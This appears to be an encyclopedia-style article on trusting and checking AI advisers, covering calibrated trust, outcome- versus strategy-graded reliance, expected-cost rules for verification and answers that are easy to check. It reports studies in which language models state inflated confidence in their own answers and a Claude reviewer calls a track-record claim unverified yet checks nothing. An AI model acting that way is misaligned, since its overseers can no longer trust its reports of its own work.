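# Trusting AI advisers when checking them is costly

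## What it means to trust, rely on and check an AI adviser

An AI adviser is an AI system that gives an answer or a recommendation to someone who then makes the decision. The advice may concern a diagnosis, a piece of code or a tax return. The recipient can seldom confirm all of it, because confirming takes time, effort, money or expertise, which make up the *verification cost* of the advice. Engineering psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers have studied when a check is worth this cost, and what could justify a person's confidence in advice that she cannot check.

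Suppose a woman rents an office on a five-year lease, wants to leave in the second year, and gives the forty-page contract to a chatbot. It answers that she may leave on sixty days' written notice under clause 14. She is the *overseer* because she decides whether to accept the output. Her confidence that the chatbot will serve her well in this matter is *trust*, and sending the notice is *reliance*. She can do either without the other. She may send the notice with little confidence in the answer because the deadline is midnight, or she may believe the answer and still pay a lawyer first because three years' rent is at stake. If she sends the notice and clause 14 applies only from the third year on, she has accepted wrong advice, which is *overreliance*. *Underreliance* is rejecting correct advice, as she would if the chatbot had read the clause correctly but she doubted it and kept paying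 rent.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some further ingredient. For the philosopher Annette Baier, that ingredient shows in how people react to failure: they feel betrayed when a friend lets them down, but only disappointed when an alarm clock breaks. By that standard, it is doubtful that anyone trusts a chatbot. Philosophers also dispute whether a person who monitors someone still trusts him. Research on automation mostly uses a less demanding notion of trust, which is enough for asking whether a person's confidence matches the adviser's reliability. But the philosophical view that trust usually has three terms (A trusts B to do X) also applies to AI advisers. The tenant may trust the chatbot to find the termination clause but not to know how local courts read such clauses.

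### Where the idea of calibrated trust comes from

The idea that trust should match reliability predates chatbots. Lee and See made this argument in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people work with machines such as autopilots and industrial controllers. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. They treated reliance as a behaviour that trust guides but does not fully determine, since an operator may trust a machine but not have time to switch it on.

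Their cases include both too much trust in automation and too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost some of the potential benefits of automation.

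*Calibration* is how closely a person's trust matches what the automation can do. Lee and See took the term from Muir (1987) and Lee and Moray (1994). On a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below.

A user's trust can match an adviser's average accuracy and still be wrong for each kind of question. Suppose the chatbot is right on 95% of the questions that the text of a lease settles and 65% of those that depend on local law, and the tenant asks equally many of each. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but if she is 80% confident in every answer, she trusts it too little on the lease and too much on local law. She lacks what Lee and See called *resolution* and *specificity*. Resolution is the degree to which differences in capability show up as differences in trust, and specificity is the degree to which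 trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. Some users do seem to make such distinctions. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, concluded from a qualitative study that people who encounter a chatbot's factual errors adjust their trust to the context, above all to the risk they perceive and the stakes, rather than losing all trust in it. A study of that kind cannot show whether the adjustments match the chatbot's real error rates.

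Trust can also match reliability by luck. The tenant may trust the chatbot because its prose sounds like a lawyer's, and the chatbot may happen to be good at leases. Her level of trust is then correct, but she would have trusted a bad chatbot with the same prose just as much. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust *warranted* if the adviser's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in what the adviser can do would, at least in theory, change the trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that, on this definition, appropriate trust need not be warranted.

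### The answer, the reasoning, the sources and the record

A check, or *verification*, is any procedure that gives evidence on whether a particular piece of advice is correct. The tenant can choose from several checks, which give evidence about different things.

She can check the answer itself by reading all forty pages with her question in mind or by paying a lawyer to do it. This is the most direct check, and in her case it is close to redoing the chatbot's work.

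A person can check an AI adviser's recommendation by going through its reasoning and asking whether each step follows from the last. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two ways this can mislead her. The adviser may give a credible reason for a bad recommendation, or a bad reason for a good one. If she spots the bad reason, she may reject a correct answer, and even if she avoids that mistake, she still has to solve the original problem from scratch.

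She can check the sources. Opening the lease at clause 14 takes a minute and would show her the words "from the third year", but it would not show her a clause 31 that overrides clause 14. She also needs a source she can open, and often there isn't one. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, give the example of an assistant that attributes an application deadline to an agency's "official notice" without linking to the notice. In 368,644 recorded chatbot answers that users had engaged with, they found language invoking research, reports, experts or some other outside authority in 31.9% of the answers, and a written-out web address in 1.33%. Some links may have dropped out when the conversations were exported, so the true gap could be smaller, but it would have to be much smaller not to matter. AI systems may also invent sources. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US federal court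 sanctioned lawyers who had submitted judicial decisions that an AI system had made up. Searching for the cases would have revealed that they were fake.

Finally, she can look at the adviser's past record. This takes little effort if somebody has already scored the chatbot's answers about leases. But a record is evidence about the adviser in general. If the chatbot has been right 95 times in 100, she still does not know whether today's answer is one of the five wrong ones. Lee and See's account of the basis of trust makes a similar distinction between an automated system's performance (what it has done) and its process (how it works). It adds the system's purpose, meaning whether people are using it for what its designers intended. The tenant could also ask, then, whether the chatbot was designed to read leases.

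### Grading the decision to rely

Overreliance and underreliance, as defined above, depend on whether the advice turned out to be right. Fok and Weld call this standard *outcome-graded reliance* and argue that it is a poor way to judge a person's conduct. They imagine someone who is right 60% of the time at some task, with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Over 100,000 questions, the person would make about 40,000 mistakes and the AI about one. If she is unsure of an answer, she should follow the AI. But if the AI happens to be wrong on that question, her reliance counts as inappropriate under outcome grading.

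In another of their cases, two loan applications are identical in every recorded detail. The bank follows the AI's recommendation to approve both, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Judged by outcome, the bank relied on the AI appropriately once and inappropriately once, although no one could have told the two applications apart.

Their alternative is *strategy-graded reliance*, under which a person relies on an AI appropriately if she accepts its recommendation when she can expect the AI to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise. This fits the 99.999% case. Fok and Weld list several possible bases for her expectation. She may consider only the AI's past performance. She may also consider features of the case, as when an experienced photographer overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow. Or she may consider the recommendation itself. Someone who knows that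 an adviser hardly ever gives a false "yes" can accept every "yes" and closely check only the "no"s.

If the tenant knows only that the chatbot is usually right about leases and that she usually struggles to understand them, sending the notice is the correct strategy on that information. But she would have had better information if she had spent a minute reading clause 14. Whether she acted well then depends on whether she should have read it. The definition leaves that open, because comparing her expected accuracy with the chatbot's does not settle it.

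Experimenters still judge reliance mostly by outcomes because they can count them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental studies of reliance on AI advice. Ten counted every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance and every rejection of right advice as underreliance. Under this method, a person who had already reached the same wrong answer before seeing the advice counts as overreliant, although the advice changed nothing. Another ten studies avoided this problem by counting only cases where either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. Raees and Papangelis also warn against using trust ratings in place of either measure, since a user may rate a system highly simply because it agrees with her.

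### What a checkable answer is worth

Many designers of AI advisers hope for *complementary performance*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, two people, Avery and Blake, achieve this with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. The task is to sort images into 1,000 classes. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. The AI's explanations let both of them tell perfectly whether its answer is correct, so each accepts the answer when it is right and otherwise solves the problem alone.

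Take 100 images. The AI is right on 10, and both people accept those. Of the remaining 90, Avery gets 80% right, which is 72, for a total of 82. Blake gets half of the 90 right, which is 45, for a total of 55. In general, if the AI is right with probability *a* and the person with probability *h*, the team's accuracy is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h* = *h* + *a* × (1 − *h*).

The gain over working alone is *a* × (1 − *h*), which is two percentage points for Avery and five for Blake. Fok and Weld use the pair to show that good reliance is not the same as good results. Both people have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance, but their results are 27 points apart.

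The sum assumes that Avery is as accurate on the 90 images the AI gets wrong as on images in general. Her accuracy would stay at 80% if she would have recognised all 10 of the images the AI gets right, and would reach 90% if she would have missed them all. The sum also leaves out the effort of checking, even though nine in ten checks end with Avery doing the work herself.

Without explanations, someone who cannot tell which answers are wrong can only decide how often to follow the adviser. If she follows it in a share *q* of cases, picked without any clue to where it errs, her accuracy is *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *h*, where *a* is the adviser's accuracy and *h* is her own. This always lies between *a* and *h*, so she does best to follow the adviser every time if it is more accurate than she is, and to ignore it otherwise. If the adviser is 99.999% accurate and she is 60% accurate, she does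 best to always follow it, and her own judgment contributes nothing. If she could check the answers, even a poor adviser could help her do better than she would alone.

Accuracy still matters when advice can be checked. An uncheckable adviser is the better choice for Avery if it is right more than 82% of the time, and for Blake the threshold is 55%. Real cases tend to fall between the extremes, because people usually have some clue about where an adviser goes wrong, such as the snow in the photographer's case.

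### The adviser's confidence and the person's trust

The adviser's stated confidence is one clue that seems to take no extra effort to get. When a chatbot's answer includes "I am 90% sure", that figure is part of the output. The tenant's trust is her own attitude, and she has to decide how much weight the figure deserves.

The confidence that AI models state tends to be too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, and found that their stated confidence averaged 88% while their accuracy averaged 79%. They were most overconfident on hard questions. On the hardest version of a task that asked for a person's age at death to within a year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability of success was 9.6%. On easy tests, most models were underconfident.

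The tenant needs to know which answers to doubt, and correcting the average would not tell her that. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) separates calibration from *discrimination*, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help her tell which answers are wrong. Lee and See's point about resolution in a person's trust applies here to the machine's confidence.

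A chatbot asked whether it is sure may also report more confidence because the answer is its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models the same answers twice, once as the model's own reply and once as the user's suggestion. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher for the "own" reply, depending on how the researchers elicited it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that, in models that do not reason step by step before answering, stated confidence predicted whether a model would answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

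Models also differ widely in how often they answer when they lack the right answer. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of its answers were wrong and it left about 9% of the questions unanswered or partly answered. When it didn't give the right answer, it therefore gave a wrong one more than half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon did so only 4% of the time. Getting an answer at all is thus much better evidence that the answer is right with some models than with others.

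People base their confidence in an AI's answer on the wrong features. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They scored discrimination as the chance that a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one, where 50% is guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, while participants scored about 59% or 60%. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

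When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases where an explanation's wording matched the model's internal probability, participants got better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to do better than the model, even where they had reason to doubt it. When they overrode its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

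## When a check is worth its cost

The tenant should have read clause 14, because reading it would have taken a minute and three years' rent depended on it. Other checks take an hour, miss many errors, or guard against a loss of only a few dollars. To decide whether such a check is worth making, a person has to compare its cost with the cost of accepting the advice unchecked and the cost of doing the task without the AI.

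Take a freelance translator who asks a chatbot whether she must charge sales tax on an invoice to a foreign client. If she acts on a wrong answer, she will owe a penalty. She can look up the rule that the chatbot cites, or she can ignore the chatbot and work through the tax authority's guidance herself. Her decision depends on six quantities, with all costs in dollars:

- *p*, the probability that the advice is right
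- *L*, the loss from acting on wrong advice
- *c*, the cost of a check
- *d*, the detection rate, or the probability that the check flags wrong advice
- *f*, the false alarm rate, or the probability that the check flags right advice
- *r*, the cost of doing the task herself, on the assumption that she then makes no mistakes

If she accepts the advice, she loses *L* whenever it is wrong, so accepting costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Doing the task herself always costs *r*.

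If she checks, she pays *c* first. When the advice is wrong, the check flags it with probability *d* and she does the task herself for *r*; otherwise the error slips through and she loses *L*. When the advice is right, there is still a probability *f* that the check flags it, and she then spends *r* for nothing. On average, checking costs

*c* + (1 − *p*)[*dr* + (1 − *d*)*L*] + *pfr*.

This is less than the cost of accepting when

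(1 − *p*)*d*(*L* − *r*) > *c* + *pfr*.

The left side is what the check saves. It catches an error with probability (1 − *p*)*d*, and each catch replaces a loss of *L* with a cost of *r*. The right side is the cost of the check plus the cost of the work that false alarms cause.

Suppose the chatbot is right 95% of the time, the check catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of right answers, and doing the task herself costs $100. The best choice then depends on the loss and on the cost of the check:

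| Loss from wrong advice | Cost of a check | Accept | Check | Do it oneself | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10 | $50 | $28.75 | $100 | Check |
| $1,000 | $60 | $50 | $78.75 | $100 | Accept |
| $5,000 | $60 | $250 | $118.75 | $100 | Do it oneself |

A check might cost $10 if the chatbot links to a one-paragraph rule, and $60 if the rule is scattered over a dozen pages.

Raising the stakes may favour checking only up to a point. With a $60 check, the translator should accept the advice if the loss is below about $1,719, check it if the loss is between $1,719 and $3,125, and do the task herself above that. The check misses one error in five, so even with it she acts on a wrong answer 1% of the time. The expected cost of those errors grows with the loss, while doing the task herself still costs $100. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) similarly concludes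 that AI agents' demand for verifying a stored memory before acting on it can rise with the stakes and then collapse. With a perfect check, demand does not collapse, because checking costs *c* + (1 − *p*)*r* regardless of the loss.

### How reliable an adviser must be to go unchecked

Solving the inequality for *p* gives the reliability above which checking no longer pays:

*p*\* = [*d*(*L* − *r*) − *c*] / [*d*(*L* − *r*) + *fr*].

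For a loss of $1,000, this is about 0.98 if the check costs $10 and about 0.91 if it costs $60. There is also a lower limit, below which the chatbot is too unreliable for the translator to use. That limit, found by setting the cost of checking equal to *r*, is about 0.69 for the $10 check and 0.87 for the $60 check. Checking is therefore the best option over a wide range of reliability if it costs $10, but only over a narrow range if it costs $60. If the check costs more than $67.50, it isn't the best option at any level of reliability.

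Doctors have had a rule of this form for decades. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and orders the test only in between. W. E. Deming proposed a simpler rule for manufacturing in 1986, which Baudin (2017) explains in a blog post. The manufacturer inspects every incoming piece if the share of defective pieces exceeds the cost of inspecting one piece divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and otherwise inspects none. The translator's rule reduces to Deming's if her check is perfect and redoing the task is free. Under Deming's rule, she would make the $10 check if the chatbot errs more than 1% of the time. Accounting for missed errors, false alarms and the cost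 of redoing the task raises that threshold to about 2%.

### Why checking looks wasteful as advisers improve

A more accurate chatbot can lead the translator to act on more wrong answers. Suppose acting on a wrong answer costs her $1,000, a check costs $10, and the chatbot's accuracy improves from 97.5% to 98.5%. At 97.5% she should check, and she misses errors in 0.5% of all answers. At 98.5% she should stop checking, so she acts on every wrong answer, or 1.5% of the total. Her average cost still falls from about $22 to $15 because she no longer pays for checks and false alarms, so stopping is the right choice if she cares only about average cost.

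The jump comes from treating the check as all or nothing. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), the worker also chooses how long to check, and her chance of having found an error rises with time, but ever more slowly. She should stop when another minute of checking is expected to save less than a minute. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it is as bad as losing 600. The best plan leaves errors in 0.85% of drafts, whether the AI gets 20% of drafts wrong or 2%. The better AI's drafts each need about 11.5 fewer minutes of checking, but the finished work has fewer errors only once the AI's own error rate falls below 0.85%.

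Checking also takes up a growing share of the time a task still requires as AI drafts fail less often. To estimate how much time AI saves, OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, adds up the model's working time, an expert's review time, and the time to redo the task when the draft fails. With the figures that Lijo uses for GPT-5, a 2025 model, an expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a draft, and has to redo 61% of drafts. Review then makes up about 30% of the 360-minute total. If drafts never failed, the total would drop to about 114 minutes, and the expert would spend 96% of it on reviews that found no failures.

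Yet such review can still be worth its cost if the possible loss is large enough. Suppose a wrong answer would cost the translator $100,000 and the chatbot is right 99.9% of the time. Accepting its answers costs her $100 on average, the same as doing the task herself. Using the $10 check lowers the average to about $35, including the price of the check. But the check catches a real error only about once in 1,250 uses, and it raises about 62 false alarms in that time. Someone who judged the check by its results so far would probably stop using it long before it caught an error.

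The translator may also get worse at checking. The rule treats her detection rate as fixed, but *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so a more accurate AI can make checking harder. It also cites a finding by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. If the translator's detection rate fell from 80% to 40%, the $10 check on a $1,000 loss would stop being worth its cost at about 96% reliability instead of 98%, so she would have reason to check less.

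### Where the assumptions fail

The translator does not know *p*, but for a single decision she can use her average estimate, because each option's expected cost is linear in *p*. If she thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be right 90% or 100% of the time, she can use 95%. If she knows only that it is right between 85% and 97% of the time, a cheap check can spare her from needing a more precise figure. For a $1,000 loss, the $10 check is the best option across that whole range. With the $60 check, she should do the task herself at 85%, check at 90% and accept the answer at 97%. She could narrow the range by checking a sample of the chatbot's past answers.

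If a worker has to guess how reliable an AI is, it is safer to guess too low. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task, but loses 33.5 minutes per task once the extra errors are counted. A worker who believes it errs ten times as often as it does loses only about 7 minutes. These figures assume that both workers still do some checking.

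The rule also assumes that the size of the loss is unrelated to the chance of an error. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, identify this assumption in Pauker and Kassirer's model and show that it fails for many diseases. It can fail for AI advice too. Suppose half the translator's questions are routine, with a 1% error rate and a $200 loss, and half are unusual, with a 9% error rate and an $1,800 loss. Multiplying the averages, which are still 5% and $1,000, gives an expected loss of $50 per question if she accepts everything, but the correct figure is $82, nearly all of it from the unusual questions. If a check costs $60, she should accept the routine answers and handle the unusual questions herself. Djulbegovic and colleagues also report that doctors have not used the threshold model widely, because its thresholds typically seem implausibly far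 from the ones they apply in practice.

Averaging makes sense for a $1,000 penalty that the translator might face several times in her career, since savings on other invoices can make up for it. It makes less sense for an irreversible loss such as bankruptcy, because she would no longer be in business to benefit from those savings. She might instead limit the chance of acting on wrong advice and choose the cheapest option within that limit. With a 95% reliable chatbot, that chance is 5% if she accepts the advice and 1% if she checks it, so neither option is good enough if she will tolerate only 0.1%. If she could correct a mistake by amending the invoice within a month at little cost, *L* would be smaller and checking less urgent.

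Losses also fall on other people. Suppose the translator's client would bear $700 of the $1,000 loss. Accepting then costs her $15 and the $10 check costs her $21.75, so she accepts, although checking would save her and the client $21.25 in total. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies this conflict between a worker and an institution that has more to lose from mistakes. The worker can do the task herself, delegate it to an AI and verify the result, or delegate it without verifying. Very small differences in her ability to verify can change which option she chooses. A more capable AI can make some workers less valuable to the institution, because those who are poor at verifying now find it worthwhile to delegate. These workers understand the AI's reliability and are acting in their own interest.

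*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) gives a medical example in which better information leads to worse treatment. Treatment helps patients with a mild or severe form of a condition but harms those with the moderate form. Without AI, the doctor investigates each case at a cost of 0.244, and treatment brings an average benefit of 0.364. An AI that reliably identifies the severe cases leads her to treat only those and stop investigating. The average benefit falls by 17.6%, to 0.30, but there is no longer an investigation cost, so the net benefit rises from 0.120 to 0.30. If the doctor bears the cost of investigating and the patients get the benefit of treatment, the doctor gains from the AI and the patients lose.

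The result depends heavily on the assumption that the translator makes no mistakes of her own. If she errs with probability *e*, doing the task herself costs *r* + *eL*. With a $5,000 loss and a $60 check, she should ignore the chatbot if she never errs. But if she gets 2% of such questions wrong, doing the task herself costs $200, checking costs $127.50 and accepting the chatbot's answer costs $250, so she should check. Checking becomes the better choice once her error rate is just over 0.4%. This assumes that her mistakes cost as much as the chatbot's and occur independently of them.

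Real error rates can be far higher. Huang and colleagues used data on one clinician who read 38 cases both alone and with an AI's output, and counted a reading as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone was right on 17 cases, and the AI alone on 14. With the AI's output, the clinician was right on 15 and took about a third less time. The two-case difference could easily be chance, but the clinician was wrong on more than half the cases both times, while the rule assumes an overseer who makes no errors.

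The values of *r* and *e* also change if people stop practising. *The Institutional Window* (2026) describes a "reliability paradox". In its model, workers keep their skill by dealing with the AI's failures, so the rarer the failures, the more cases they must work through themselves to stay competent. For radiology, the model implies that radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from the AI. Accepting good advice today can therefore make it harder to do without the AI later, and the rule does not account for this.

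### The value of information

This rule applies what decision theory calls the *value of information*, the most that a person should pay to learn something before deciding. For the translator, the check's value is the cost of her best option without it minus what she would pay on average if the check were free. With a $1,000 loss, her best option without the check is to accept, which costs $50 on average. A free check would lower that to $18.75, so the check is worth $31.25, and she should pay $10 for it but not $60. With a $5,000 loss, her best option without the check is to do the task herself for $100, and the check is worth $41.25. A $60 check is still too expensive, although it would save her over $130 compared with accepting.

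A theorem guarantees that these values are never negative. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces it to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson, though philosophers usually cite I. J. Good's 1967 version. Frank Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note he never published himself, also contains a proof. The theorem says that if evidence is free and a person updates her beliefs on it in the standard way, she can expect to do at least as well by looking at it before she decides. She can expect to do strictly better if the evidence might make another option look better than her original choice. The guarantee holds only on average, so a false alarm may still cost the translator $100 when the chatbot's answer was right.

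A check is worth nothing if its result could not change the decision. If the chatbot is more than about 99.3% reliable, fewer than one in ten flagged answers would be wrong. With a $1,000 loss, the translator should then accept even a flagged answer, so she has no use for the check even if it is free. The check is also useless if the chatbot is 95% reliable but the loss exceeds $9,125, because she should then do the task herself even when the answer passes.

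The value of a check depends on when it is made. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tested this on AI agents that fix software. The agents solved 76.6% of problems when only the closing stage of their work was checked (4% of steps), but 75.0% when every fifth step was checked (21% of steps). A weak check can also show whether a stronger one is needed. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) derives a rule for using the weak check's score to decide whether to accept an answer, reject it or run the stronger check.

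The theorem depends on how people represent uncertainty and risk. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele show that it does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, such as a translator who will say only that the chatbot is right between 85% and 97% of the time. On the decision theories Bradley and Steele consider plausible for such people, turning down free evidence can be rational. This gives the translator no general reason to avoid checks, but the theorem alone cannot show that she should want one.

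### How AI models decide whether to check

AI models increasingly face the same decision because they work with other AI models whose output may be wrong. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on simulated collaborations with imperfect partners. The instructions gave every probability and price, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly. In 74 scenarios, the model worked with two partners and might later replace one of them. It could first pay to test either partner. Testing was the best choice in 42 of these scenarios, and skipping the test was best in the other 32.

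| Model | Needless tests (of 32) | Worthwhile tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 2 |

The models bought a test in 48% of the cases where they should have skipped it, and skipped it in 7% of the cases where they should have bought one. Of the 108 needless tests, 61 had no value, because no result could have improved a later decision. Others had some value but cost more than they were worth. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced later losses by 0.046.

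The same models often missed cheaper ways to learn. In 15 other scenarios, the best first move cost slightly more initially but revealed how good a partner was. In one, relying on a single adviser's route cost 1.860, compared with 1.837 for reserving two advisers' routes, but it would show whether that adviser was good, which lowered the expected total cost over three rounds from 9.282 to 8.681. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best first move in all 15 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 in one and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, Sonnet always paid for an explicit audit when one was available but never chose the work assignment that would have given it similar information.

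These models knew the true probabilities, but Lijo tested what happens when a reviewer has the wrong ones. A Claude model reviewed AI-written briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, and could look up any figure. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 600. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it nearly followed this rule. At 2% it usually checked nothing, and at 10% or more it checked everything. He then told it that 3% of briefs contained an error when the true figure was 30%. In 29 of 40 reviews it looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. In another 40 reviews, Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the track record as unverified, but in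 26 of them the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

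## Which answers are easier to check than to produce

The translator's choice depended largely on how hard the answer was to check, which may have little to do with how hard it was to find. The difference between the effort needed to produce an answer and the effort needed to check it is called the *asymmetry of verification*, and it varies greatly between questions.

### Certificates

Suppose an AI says that a large maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. A person who gets only that answer must take it on faith or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the route, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld use this case to explain when an AI's explanation helps someone decide. The drawn route is a *certificate*, extra information that comes with an answer and makes its correctness quick to confirm. Checking it takes time proportional to the route's length,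 however many dead ends the maze has.

They compare the maze with graph colouring. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. The question is whether three colours are enough to colour every point so that no two joined points share a colour. A school faces this problem when it has to fit its exams into three time slots. Each exam is a point, and a line joins any two exams that have a student in common. With 100 exams there are 3¹⁰⁰ ways to assign the slots, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every such timetable. But if the graph has 300 lines, checking a finished timetable takes only 300 comparisons.

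Both questions belong to a class called *NP*. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in *polynomial time*, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Doubling the number of exams might multiply the checking time by four or eight, but in an exponential search, every few extra exams can double the time.

This definition requires only that answers be easy to check, so NP also contains questions that are easy to solve. The maze is one of them, because a computer can search it in time proportional to its size, though a person with a pencil still saves effort by following a drawn route. The hardest questions in NP are the *NP-complete* ones, which include three-colouring. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for everything in NP.

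Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. This conjecture is called P ≠ NP, where P is the class of questions a computer can solve in polynomial time. It remains unproved, but Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI proofs of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day in November 2026. Researchers had considered that result a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

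Factoring is much harder to do than to check. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, recovering them from the product is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed pair takes a split second. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, uses this example to argue that an unreliable AI is acceptable when its solutions are far easier to verify than to generate. This holds if the check is perfect, since an AI that is right on 10% of independent attempts would then need ten attempts on average. But if the check passes 1% of wrong answers and every right one, about 8% of the answers that pass will be wrong, and that share grows as the AI becomes less reliable unless the check improves.

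### Cheaper, equal and dearer checks

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, sorts tasks by comparing the effort of solving them with the effort of checking a solution. A sudoku takes a long time to solve because the solver has to try many candidates, but a completed grid is trivial to check. Questions in BrowseComp, a test of web research, can require a search through hundreds of websites, while a proposed answer is often quick to compare with the conditions in the question. Wei also lists a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although any layperson can quickly see whether it works. A layperson can confirm that posting a photo works but could not tell by clicking around whether the site leaks passwords, so the difficulty of a check depends on what the person wants to know.

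For other tasks, checking an answer takes about as much work as producing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers more or less requires adding them again. Wei says the same of some data-processing programs, where following another person's code takes as long as writing one's own.

Other answers take longer to check than to produce. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. Wei's other example is an essay, since confirming every statement in it may take longer than writing it. This matters for chatbots because they write so fast. If a chatbot writes an essay in seconds, and it contains 40 factual statements that each take three minutes to look up, the reader needs two hours to check them all.

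Wei also argues that it is easier to train AI on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, because training needs a signal of which answers are good. He calls this *verifier's law* and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to check and AI has solved most of them. He adds that a benchmark that was hard to check would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because it leaves few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. But if the law holds even roughly, it is awkward for users, because developers can train an adviser most directly on the answers that users could have checked anyway.

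### Preparing a check in advance

Some of the work of checking can be done in advance. A teacher with an answer key can mark a competition mathematics problem at a glance, and a programming exercise website with good test cases can judge any number of submitted programs without anybody reading them. Wei describes this preparation as a way to improve the asymmetry between producing an answer and checking it.

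Preparing a way to check answers saves time only if there are enough similar answers to check. Suppose a teacher spends ten hours writing tests that cut the time to mark a program from an hour to five minutes. She saves 55 minutes per program, so she recovers the ten hours by the eleventh. The tenant with one question about a lease would gain nothing from such preparation, but a company that answers thousands of questions about leases might.

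Preparation may also make only some answers easier to check. Wei's example is the request "Name a Dutch soccer player". A list of famous players confirms any name on it, but a name that isn't there may still belong to a lesser-known player, so somebody has to look further.

An AI adviser can make an answer easier to check by choosing what to show with it, but the same kind of display may help on one question and mislead on another. Fok and Weld give two cases in which an AI highlights text. In the first, the AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm, which is all the reader needs to check the answer. In the second, the AI is asked whether a film review is positive. It answers "positive" and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The reader has to read the whole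 review to catch the mistake, which is the work she hoped to avoid.

A partial certificate can still be useful. Fok and Weld argue that a drawing of 90% of the route through a maze might save enough effort to be worthwhile, because the person would have to search only the last stretch.

### Checks that work in one direction

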